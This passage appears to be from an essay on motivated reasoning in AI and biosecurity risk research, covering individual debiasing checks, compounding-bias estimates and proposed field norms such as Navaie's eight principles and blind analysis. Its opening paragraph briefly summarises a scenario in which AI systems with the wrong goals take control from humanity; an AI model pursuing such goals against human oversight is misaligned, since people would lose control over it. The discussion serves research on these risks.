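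Readers can also reject the ending too quickly. A reader who finds the biological weapon far-fetched has a reason to doubt one plot, but Lifland thinks humanity has lost control once everybody relies on AI systems with the wrong goals, whichever weapon those systems use. To disagree with him, the reader would have to explain why AI systems wouldn't have such goals, or why people would notice in time.

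## Checks that researchers can run on their own reasoning

Eli Lifland suspected himself of motivated reasoning when he hesitated to warn readers how much the timelines model for *AI 2027* relied on guesses. Psychologists and philosophers have devised checks for people who might not notice their own motivated reasoning without a prompt. In most of these checks, the researcher imagines that one detail, such as a study's result, is different and asks whether her judgement would change.

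Suppose Ben, who has built his career on the danger of laboratory accidents, reads a report that accidental infections at thirty laboratories rose from 20 in one year to 40 five years later. The report compares only those two years, and staff may have become more willing to report accidents. Ben decides that the finding is three times as likely if a laboratory accident is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, so he raises his estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 25%. Clara, who works in such a laboratory and would much prefer the danger to be imaginary, points to the report's flaws and keeps her estimate at 10%.

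### Imagining the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared one of these checks with a simple request to be fair. It built on a 1979 experiment in which 48 Stanford students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. The students rated how well each study was conducted, from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other one, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower (Guess and Coppock, 2020).

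In 1984, Lord and his colleagues asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible when judging a study, and asked others to consider how they would have judged it if it had found the opposite. The second instruction reduced bias more, both here and in a parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, the researchers also prompted people indirectly, using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. A request to be fair may achieve little because people already think they are being fair, whereas a question about the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

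Ben can ask what he would have thought if infections had fallen from 40 to 20. He would have objected that two years are too few to establish a trend, and this objection applies equally to the rise. So he lowers his likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5, which reduces his probability from 25% to 14%. Clara realises that she would have welcomed a fall without asking how many years the report covered. She raises her likelihood ratio from 1 to 1.5 and also reaches 14%.

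They won't always agree, because a flaw can legitimately count more against one result than against its opposite. If staff have become more willing to report accidents, that could explain a rise in reported accidents, but it would make a fall more convincing. Clara would then be right to trust a fall more than a rise. The check only requires her to give a reason for the difference, and she could still exaggerate how much reporting had changed.

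### How well the remedy works

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment online with 118 people and found similar gaps, of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. Their result confirms the bias, but they did not test the 1984 remedy.

*I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports the same bias in a dispute about harm. People who believed that violent video games have harmful effects rated a study that found an effect 1.50 points higher than one that found none. Sceptics rated the study that found an effect 0.79 points lower than the other. The believers' gap was larger, but whether they were more biased depends on how much the studies differed in quality. If the study that found an effect deserved a rating 0.36 points higher than the other, both groups were wrong by about 1.15 points.

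People can learn from evidence even when they rate it harshly. The students in 1979 said that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views, but they had all read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied the mixture, supporters and opponents both moved towards whichever side the evidence favoured. A reassuring study may therefore change Ben's beliefs more than his criticism of it suggests.

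Considering the opposite has helped with other kinds of judgement. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts relied less on a number they had just seen if they first listed arguments against it. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* reports that people trained to think in opposites were better at discovering a hidden rule. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered participants' inflated ratings of a supplier on cost from 6.21 to 5.75, but made no clear difference to their ratings of its service.

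Similar exercises can fail altogether. An earlier study had suggested that people become less extreme after trying to explain how a policy would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three attempts to replicate this result, with 306, 405 and 343 people. None of the attempts found a statistically significant main effect.

According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the exercise may work because people who consider an opposing possibility compromise between the two views, or because they feel less certain and move towards the middle. Either would make their answers more moderate, including answers that were already right. If a sceptic correctly puts a risk at 0.1% and the exercise moves her a tenth of the way towards 50%, she will end up at about 5%, fifty times too high. She can reduce this problem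 by using the exercise to judge a study's quality, then working out separately how much that study should change her probability.

Researchers can imagine any alternative outcome, not just the exact opposite. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites work by Hirt and Markman in which this had similar benefits. Ben could look for other explanations of the rise, such as new staff or a change in the type of experiment, and he should write them down. In the version of the exercise in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, participants had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis.

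### Galef's thought experiments

In *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef contrasts a "soldier mindset", in which people defend what they already believe, with a "scout mindset", in which they try to see things as they are. Matuschak's notes on the book list five thought experiments for noticing bias. The table applies them to the report on infections.

| Test | Ben's question | Clara's question |
|---|---|---|
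| Double standard | "I criticise companies for announcing results before anyone has reviewed them. Do I criticise campaigners who do the same?" | "I accuse campaigners of picking alarming years. Does my laboratory pick its best ones?" |
| Outsider | "What would someone with no career in this field conclude?" | "What would someone who had never worked in a laboratory conclude?" |
| Conformity | "Would I still believe the report if my colleagues thought it was poor?" | "Would I still dismiss it if my colleagues took it seriously?" |
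| Selective sceptic | "Would these methods persuade me if infections had fallen?" | "Would I have looked for flaws if infections had fallen?" |
| Status quo | "If my institute didn't exist, would I recommend founding it?" | "If stricter safety rules were already in force, would I vote to relax them?" |

The selective sceptic test is close to the question Lord and his colleagues asked. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* calls it a variation of the double standard test. In that test, as Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) describes it, you ask whether you judge other people's behaviour by a standard you wouldn't apply to yourself. Both tests can show that Ben is inconsistent, but not which of his two standards is wrong. He could become consistent by trusting everyone's unreviewed results, but that would be worse.

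The outsider test has some experimental support. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* notes that people are less prone to underestimate how long a task will take (the planning fallacy) when somebody else is doing it. But Ben has to imagine his outsider, and he may imagine one who agrees with him. The outsider also lacks some of the insider's knowledge. Clara has seen how staff record accidents, and she shouldn't discard what she learned just because she learned it at work.

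Failing the conformity test can be reasonable too, because Ben's colleagues might have noticed a mistake he missed. But he has a problem if he would change his mind without caring whether they had a reason.

### Attachment to the way things are

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a more specific check for attachment to the status quo, which they called the reversal test. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, she should ask whether reducing it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she should explain why the present amount is about right. If she can't, she may prefer it only because she is used to it.

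After reading the report, Clara still opposes halving the number of experiments on dangerous viruses, because medicine would suffer. She also opposes doubling it, because there would be more accidents. Past budgets largely determined the present number, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the best one. She may have a good answer, for example that any large change would waste equipment and staff skills. That answer justifies keeping the present number for now, but it doesn't show that a laboratory system designed from scratch should have the same number.

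Ben thinks that halving the number would be good and doubling it would be bad, so he passes the reversal test. He may still have greatly exaggerated the danger, since the test can't detect bias in someone who wants change. If Ben and Clara used only this test, they could wrongly conclude that only Clara was biased.

### When one option is best for everything

*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) describes a man, Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend tells him she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. This would be a remarkable coincidence, and Oliver's love of opera is a more likely explanation for his claim.

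It is less of a coincidence for one option to be best for several goals when there are few options or the goals are closely related. If there are 20 options and three unrelated goals, the chance that the same option is best for all three is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. With only two options and two unrelated goals, the chance is one in two. If the scores for those two goals instead follow a bell-shaped distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to two in three.

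The best option for one goal is usually not the best for another, even when the goals are closely related. Fast runners tend to throw well, but the best runner is rarely the best thrower, because elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Lewis adds that many other options are nearly as good for the first goal, and one of them will probably be better for the second.

A researcher who concludes that one policy is best for several goals should ask what they would recommend if they cared about only one of those goals and had never heard of the dispute over that policy. Ben might conclude from the report that stricter laboratory rules would do more than any other policy to prevent human extinction, reduce ordinary disease and increase trust in science. Someone who set out to reduce ordinary disease would probably consider vaccines and clean water first. Clara should ask the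 same question if she says that keeping the present rules is best for medical progress, public safety and taxpayers.

Weaker claims are less suspicious. Ben could reasonably say that stricter rules are the best protection against extinction and would also do some good for public health. A stronger claim may also be true if the goals have a common cause. For example, a policy that prevents pandemics would protect both lives and budgets.

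Another warning sign, according to Lewis, is changing your mind about an important question but not about anything that should depend on it. Suppose Ben learns that most of the 40 infections were recording errors, then says that poor records make his research more urgent than ever. He may be right, but he should ask why his recommendation didn't change when he lost the evidence for it.

Specialists may agree because they know something others don't. To check this, Lewis suggests looking at the order in which people met the relevant considerations. If people who learn about opera first tend to favour it, while those who think about human welfare first don't, one of the groups is probably biased. He admits that he made suspicious arguments himself for charities that fight global poverty. He couldn't think of good examples of such arguments among people who work on the far future, and attributed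 this to his own bias or a selection effect.

### How small biases might add up

None of the checks so far measures the total effect of a researcher's biases. Seth Herd, who studied the neuroscience of bias before he began working on AI alignment in 2022, tried to calculate it roughly in an essay on confirmation bias in thinking about AI risk. Besides how people choose, judge and remember evidence, he considered how they frame a question. He found that Carlsmith's list of steps to disaster and Soares's list of conditions for survival pushed his own estimate in opposite directions unless he deliberately tried to reconcile them.

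Herd expressed each bias as a factor that multiplies a person's odds, like a likelihood ratio. He then counted every stage a second time, because people also rely on evidence and arguments from others they trust, who have biases too. The table shows his figures for two of his four types of thinker.

| Source of bias | Scientist who chooses evidence carefully | Typical study participant |
|---|---|---|
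| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Choosing evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The same four stages, through trusted people | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| All of these multiplied | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| After allowing for biases that push different ways | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Resulting belief, where the evidence supports 50% | 69% | 86% |

The final figure was 58% for someone who works hard to remove bias at every stage and 97% for someone with strong motives in an echo chamber. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of a catastrophe, the scientist's factor of 2.3 would raise Ben's estimate to 20% and lower Clara's to 4.6%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of more than four, even though the bias at each stage looks small.

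Herd stresses that the numbers are very rough, and several of his assumptions are questionable. For example, he converted people's tendency to rate welcome evidence about 12% higher into a factor of 1.12. But Guess and Coppock's participants rated unwelcome studies harshly and still shifted their beliefs toward the evidence, so a bias in ratings may not cause an equal bias in beliefs.

The factor of 1.9 comes from Hart and colleagues' finding that people choose nearly two supporting articles for every opposing one. How much this changes someone's odds depends on how informative the articles are. Suppose Ben reads four articles on his side and two on the other. If each supporting article has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each opposing one a ratio of 1/3, the two extra articles multiply his odds by 9. If the ratios are 1.1 and 1/1.1, the extra articles multiply his odds by only 1.21.

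Herd found no adequate evidence on framing, so those figures are guesses, and so is his assumption that social influences are about as strong as individual ones. His allowance for biases that push in different directions is also generous to his conclusion. He appears to have kept 70% of the amount by which each total exceeds 1. If instead 70% of the total push goes one way and 30% goes the other, the typical participant's factor becomes

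$$9.0^{\,0.7-0.3} \approx 2.4$$

and a belief that should be 50% becomes 71%, not 86%. Herd's calculation also leaves out the tendency of people in a community to copy one another's conclusions, which could make the true figure higher. His general claim that biases compound is more plausible than any of the totals.

### Herd's remedies, and people who are not confident enough

Herd recommends reading widely, getting to know people one disagrees with, and steelmanning (building the best case for a view one rejects). He also suggests paying attention to feelings. When Ben notices that he doesn't want to open a reassuring paper, he can ask whether he dislikes its author or dreads having to change his mind. Ben can also notice when he stops thinking. If he always stops once he reaches a conclusion he likes, he may be biased even if every step of his reasoning was sound.

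Herd favours giving two estimates, so that colleagues don't count the same evidence several times. Ben might say that he puts the risk at 15% on his own reading, and at 25% after taking account of what other specialists think. A colleague can then treat the 15% as Ben's contribution. If he gave only the 25%, she might count the other specialists' opinions twice, first from them and then from Ben. Herd also recommends stating ranges instead of single figures, and being polite, because people tend to resist the arguments of opponents who irritate them. He calls all these remedies speculative.

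Some readers objected to his conclusion that nearly everyone is too confident. One had taken the quiz in Galef's book, which compares how sure people are of their answers with how often they are right, and was quite underconfident. Another had made forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus for several months and found he needed to raise his confidence slightly, though he thought he might have overcorrected after reading about superforecasters. He vaguely recalled that about a fifth of people are underconfident. A third argued that someone who really understands the arguments on every side can sometimes be justifiably confident even when experts disagree.

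Herd accepted that underconfidence exists and had warned in a footnote that his essay might cause it, but he thought it was much less common. The quiz and the forecasts concerned questions with known answers, so they can't show whether the same readers are underconfident about AI. It's also unclear what less confidence would mean for a risk estimate, since it would lower a 90% estimate of extinction risk but raise a 0.1% estimate. If everyone followed the advice, their estimates would move closer together without anyone having learned anything about the risk.

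### Why self-checks may miss the bias

Emily Pronin and other psychologists have found that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. If a biased search for evidence feels like honest inquiry, as Kunda thought, Ben will find nothing suspicious when he reviews his own thinking. He can't observe Clara's thoughts, so he judges her by her conclusions and her job. He should therefore be wary if he runs the checks on both of them and keeps finding bias only in her reasoning.

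Intelligence and knowledge may not protect researchers from motivated reasoning. According to Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, Galef argues that intelligence and education can make people better at holding on to incorrect views. Herd describes an experiment in which Taber and Lodge told participants to set their feelings aside and be objective about political arguments. The participants with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge still spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly finding fault with them.

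By contrast, ability helped people overall in Cefala and colleagues' experiment on politicised news, though not on every topic. Herd reports that a well-known finding by Dan Kahan, that people who are good with numbers show more bias, has not held up in replications. But he adds that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias either.

A clever researcher can find a respectable excuse for failing any of these checks, since each has honest exceptions. Ben can say that the outsider lacks his knowledge, or that a fall in infections would have been less credible than a rise. He will find it harder to make excuses if he grades a report's methods before he sees its result, as half of Celniker's participants did, and notes how much each flaw would matter whichever way the result came out. He could also show his notes to Clara, who has good reason to look for what he missed.

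## Checks that a research field can impose

Nothing obliges Ben to show his notes to Clara, so he may never do it. Journals, funders and institutes could require it by making outside checks a condition of publication or pay. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in the field in Oxford and Cambridge respectively, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk relied on a few rich donors, a narrow community and contestable assumptions, and they proposed reforms.

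### Donors, insiders and assumptions

By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, founded by two billionaires, had given $99 million for work on biosecurity and pandemics and $196 million for work on risks from AI, not all of them existential. It had also given over $14 million to Cremer's own institute. The main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The field's most influential definitions of existential risk included moral assumptions. Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Two people who agreed on the probability of every outcome could therefore still disagree about the size of the existential risk.

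Cremer and Kemp also suspected the field of something close to good-story bias. They thought researchers put AI ahead of better-documented dangers such as climate change because "a seemingly more complete story can be told" about how AI might kill everyone. They didn't test this, and researchers might have had other reasons to worry more about AI.

The grants show who paid for the research, but not whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Cremer gave more direct evidence in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post about the paper. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.) She wrote that senior scholars had privately warned that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding, and that some had tried to stop publication. She and Kemp didn't know whether the fear of losing funding was justified.

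Several funders replied that it wasn't. One commenter wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher William MacAskill offered to help fund critical work. Such assurances are easy to give, so a record of grants to critics would be better evidence. Even if the funders were sincere, researchers who feared them might have kept quiet, leaving readers with too few critical papers.

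Another commenter thought the paper covered too much and gave too little argument for it. They said funders should eventually withdraw money from people who consistently argue badly, but conceded that people who hold the prevailing view will find it hard to tell bad criticism from criticism they dislike. Others replied that funding should not depend on agreement with the funder. A funder could partly avoid the problem by grading studies blind, as in Celniker's experiments.

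Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to state their assumptions, borrow methods from the study of natural disasters, and estimate the probability of extinction separately from judging how bad it would be. They wanted the field to recruit people with more varied beliefs, and they wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge its policy recommendations. In her forum post, Cremer also called for breaking up the large funding bodies and making funding decisions transparent.

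Recruiting people with different motives should expose more errors, but it helps less with biases that nearly everyone shares. Members of a citizens' assembly have seen the same disaster films as researchers, and most would prefer not to think about everyone dying. An assembly is therefore better suited to deciding which risks are acceptable than to estimating how likely they are.

### Eight principles for AI safety research

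Those reforms mostly concern who does the research and who judges it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of eight principles for what reviewers should look for in a single paper. The last column of the table gives a form of motivated reasoning that each principle might catch.

| Principle | What researchers must do | What it might catch |
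|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Register plans in advance; release code, data and models | Changing the analysis after an unwelcome result |
| 2. Full reporting | Report failures; disclose funding, conflicts of interest and privileged access | Leaving out unwelcome results |
| 3. Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to measured evidence | Exaggerating a welcome result |
| 4. Independent verification | Have another team try to break any major safety claim | Ending the search for errors too soon |
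| 5. Care of data and code | Keep labelled versions in a permanent archive | Quietly altering the evidence later |
| 6. Red-teaming | Invite critics to attack the work and publish what they find | Ignoring good objections |
| 7. Uncertainty accounting | List assumptions, unknowns and findings that would refute the claim | Forgetting inconvenient doubts |
| 8. Epistemic hygiene | Label conjecture; appoint devil's advocates | Treating a possibility as a fact |

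Independent verification and red-teaming are the most promising of these, because they don't rely on authors to notice their own bias. Registration and full reporting leave authors fewer chances to favour a result. The list of uncertainties can fail more easily, since Ben could sincerely fill it with minor doubts and miss the one that matters. Readers can learn from a conflict-of-interest disclosure that an author has a motive, but not whether it affected the work.

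For each principle, reviewers give a paper 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if the paper clearly meets the standard. When in doubt, they choose the lower score. For independent verification, thorough checks by the original team earn a 1. A 2 normally requires an outside team to have repeated the study or attacked its central claim. But the detailed instructions also allow a 2 if the original team invites outsiders to do this and provides the materials and a clear protocol, so a paper could score 2 before any outsider had checked it.

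The eighth principle differs between the list and the scoring guide. The guide calls it "decision relevance" and gives credit for explaining how others should use the findings, so a paper could score well on it without labelling its conjectures. The code therefore doesn't directly score the labelling of conjectures, which would do most to prevent the dropped conditions Nordmann described.

The requirements increase with the stakes. Authors of exploratory work need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts, whereas a claim that someone uses to justify releasing an AI system or making a policy must normally satisfy all eight principles. Not everything has to be public, because some material could help people cause harm or reveal trade secrets. Navaie allows four levels of disclosure:

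- Authors publish everything they legally can.
- They publish the work but remove sensitive details.
- They share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders.
- They announce that the material exists and release it later.

Navaie wants researchers to scrutinise every claim of safety as though it were false. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to release a system, since a mistake might be irreversible. But if researchers also estimate risk this way, the whole field could end up with Ben's bias. He ended at 46% instead of 10% because he held reassuring evidence to a harsher standard than alarming evidence. Researchers could avoid this by holding both kinds of evidence to the same standard, and then requiring a very low estimated risk before anyone releases the system.

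### Two small tests of the code

Navaie registered a plan for two people to code at least 30 randomly sampled papers on AI alignment. So far he has reported a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Only one met the standard for transparency, and only one met that for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

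The 95% confidence interval for this last result is 0 to 27.8%. If 27.8% of all alignment papers cited such a check, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of ten randomly drawn papers cited one. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field.

That conclusion is too strong. The interval allows for an unlucky draw of papers, but not for mistakes by the coder, who had designed the code and had a reason to hope that the field needed it. Also, other teams usually check a finding after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite the check. The pilot is better evidence that authors seldom arrange an outside check before they publish.

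In a separate exercise, Navaie's team scored eight influential papers on all eight principles. The team chose the papers as illustrations, so the scores can't represent the field. One person did most of the scoring, and a second independently scored three of the papers, giving 24 pairs of scores. The two agreed exactly on 83% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.79.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. In its simplest form,

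$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each score. Suppose two coders each mark 90% of papers "absent" and agree on 90% of papers. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Navaie's weighted version treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as four times as serious as one between 0 and 1.

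A kappa of 0.79 suggests that two people can read the instructions in much the same way. It doesn't show that their scores are right, because coders with the same training or hopes can make the same mistakes. It also doesn't show that high-scoring papers are more reliable or less biased.

Even the agreement between coders may be less informative than it looks, because two coders could agree on many of the 24 scores by learning which principles papers usually fail, without being able to tell a better paper from a worse one. All eight papers scored 0 on full reporting and on uncertainty accounting, and the average for proportionate claims and for decision relevance was exactly 1 in every research area. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but his table gives averages of 0.75 for papers on learning from human preferences and 1 for those on interpretability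 and robustness.

Navaie accepts that the code is an unvalidated proposal. He plans to add coders and papers, and then to compare papers that follow such practices with similar papers that don't. Careful teams might both follow the practices and make fewer mistakes, so this comparison could overstate the code's effect. He also proposes a trial in which a journal, funder or laboratory adopts the code for only some projects. If the organisers assigned projects at random, they could measure the code's effect on errors. To measure its effect on motivated reasoning, they could give the same data to teams hoping for opposite results and see whether the code brought their conclusions closer together.

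### Fixing the analysis and hiding the result

Researchers in other fields already use procedures that limit how much their motives can affect their findings. One is preregistration, which Navaie's code includes: researchers publicly record their question, main measure and method of analysis before they know the results.

Most data can be analysed in several reasonable ways. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. If a researcher tries ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even an honest researcher may end up trying several analyses, because she may keep looking for mistakes until the result seems right and then stop.

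In 2015, for example, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not generally have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 published trials showed a significant benefit on that outcome. From 2000 onwards, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may explain much of the fall, but this was a comparison over time, not an experiment. Standard treatments had also improved, which would make it harder for a new one to show a benefit.

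Physicists often use blind analysis, hiding the result from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it. Physicists on the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast the magnetic axis of muons (heavier relatives of electrons) rotates in a magnetic field. A mismatch with theory might have revealed unknown particles, so they had an exciting result to hope for. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency. The team could check their equipment, compare methods and correct errors, but without that frequency they couldn't convert their measurements into a final value. They learned the frequency in 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was finished.

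Preregistration requires researchers to foresee problems, which is hard with an unfamiliar kind of data. Blind analysis lets them adjust their methods when something unexpected comes up, as long as they can do so without seeing which answer the change supports.

### What a forecaster could fix or hide

A forecaster can state in advance how she defines the event, which data she will use, and when she will revise her estimate. If she makes several predictions, she can also decide in advance how to weight them when she grades herself. If the *AI 2027* team had published its rules for grading its 2025 predictions before the year began, readers would not need to wonder whether its grading choices were generous.

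Researchers can also list tests that their model must pass. Titotal found a bug in the *AI 2027* timelines model by running it backwards to 2022, and a team could commit to such a test before building its model. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) discusses ranking the methods that researchers use to estimate existential risks. If a field agreed on a ranking before anyone applied the methods to a particular danger, nobody could favour a method because they liked its answer.

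Blind analysis could work for some forecasts too. Suppose a colleague adds 31 months to every date a model produces and keeps the number secret from the forecaster. When the real output is August 2027, she sees March 2030. She can still see that changing one assumption moves the date by two years, but she can't tell whether the date suits her. She would correct the code, choose the growth curve and declare the model finished before her colleague revealed the number.

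This would fail for a model as simple as the one that reached infinity after 45 months, because the researcher could work out the answer on paper. It also can't hide what she already knows. Most data on AI progress is public, so someone who registers a plan to extend a trend may have chosen the trend after seeing where it leads.

Neither procedure helps with other parts of a forecast. If Ana guesses a 10% chance of catastrophe after some event, registering the guess doesn't make it more accurate. She also can't list routes to disaster she hasn't imagined. If she is forecasting extinction, no later result will show whether her plan led to the right answer.

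Someone writing a scenario could draw its ending at random before starting, from a list of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This would stop the writer from picking the most exciting future. It wouldn't correct a list that left out the dull outcomes, and readers might still mistake the selected outcome for a prediction.

### What formal rules would cost

These checks take time and money. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their AI safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Delay may matter even more than money, because a sound warning is useless if it arrives too late. If the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles every 4.5 months, as *AI 2027* assumed for early 2025, a paper that spends nine months in verification will describe systems that can only do tasks a quarter as long as the newest systems can. Lighter rules for exploratory work help,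 but most research on speculative risks is exploratory, so the strictest checks would seldom apply to it.

A laboratory that is alone in adopting the code also takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie therefore wants journals, funders and regulators to impose the rules on everyone.

Claims are harder to check when the evidence is secret. A biologist who says she has found an easy way to make a deadly virus should not publish the recipe, but then most readers can't check whether it would work. A company could also hide an embarrassing test result by calling it too dangerous to release. Navaie would require a committee to record publicly what kind of material it has withheld, under whose names, and when it will reconsider. Anyone could appeal, and at least half the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case.

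Those rules would make excuses harder to sustain. But the study's leader sits on the first committee, and she may have the most to gain from secrecy. Vetted outsiders could check the hidden material, but in a field as small as the one Cremer and Kemp described, they might share her funders and assumptions.

Researchers can also follow rules just for show. A team might register a vague plan, invite a friendly critic or bury a serious flaw in a list of trivial ones. Navaie's remedies include random audits and a lottery that picks important claims for outside verification. If the lottery picked one claim in five, a laboratory that made five weak claims would have a 67% chance of having at least one tested. That risk should deter people who know their work is weak. It would deter motivated reasoners less, since they expect to pass, but the tests could still expose their mistakes.

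Finally, people with established views usually write the rules and judge who has met them. Verification is harder for a newcomer without staff or access to private AI systems, so Navaie proposes shared testing tools and grants for computing. Judges may also apply a rule unevenly. Cremer said that she and Kemp wrote 28 versions of their paper and consulted more than 20 reviewers, and that their claims faced a much heavier burden of proof than more orthodox ones. Her critics could answer that the paper needed the scrutiny.

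A journal could test for such double standards by randomly sending each reviewer one of two versions of a paper about laboratory accidents, identical except that one reports an alarming result and the other a reassuring one. If reviewers demanded more checks of one version than the other, the editor would know which kind of result faced the stricter standard in practice.
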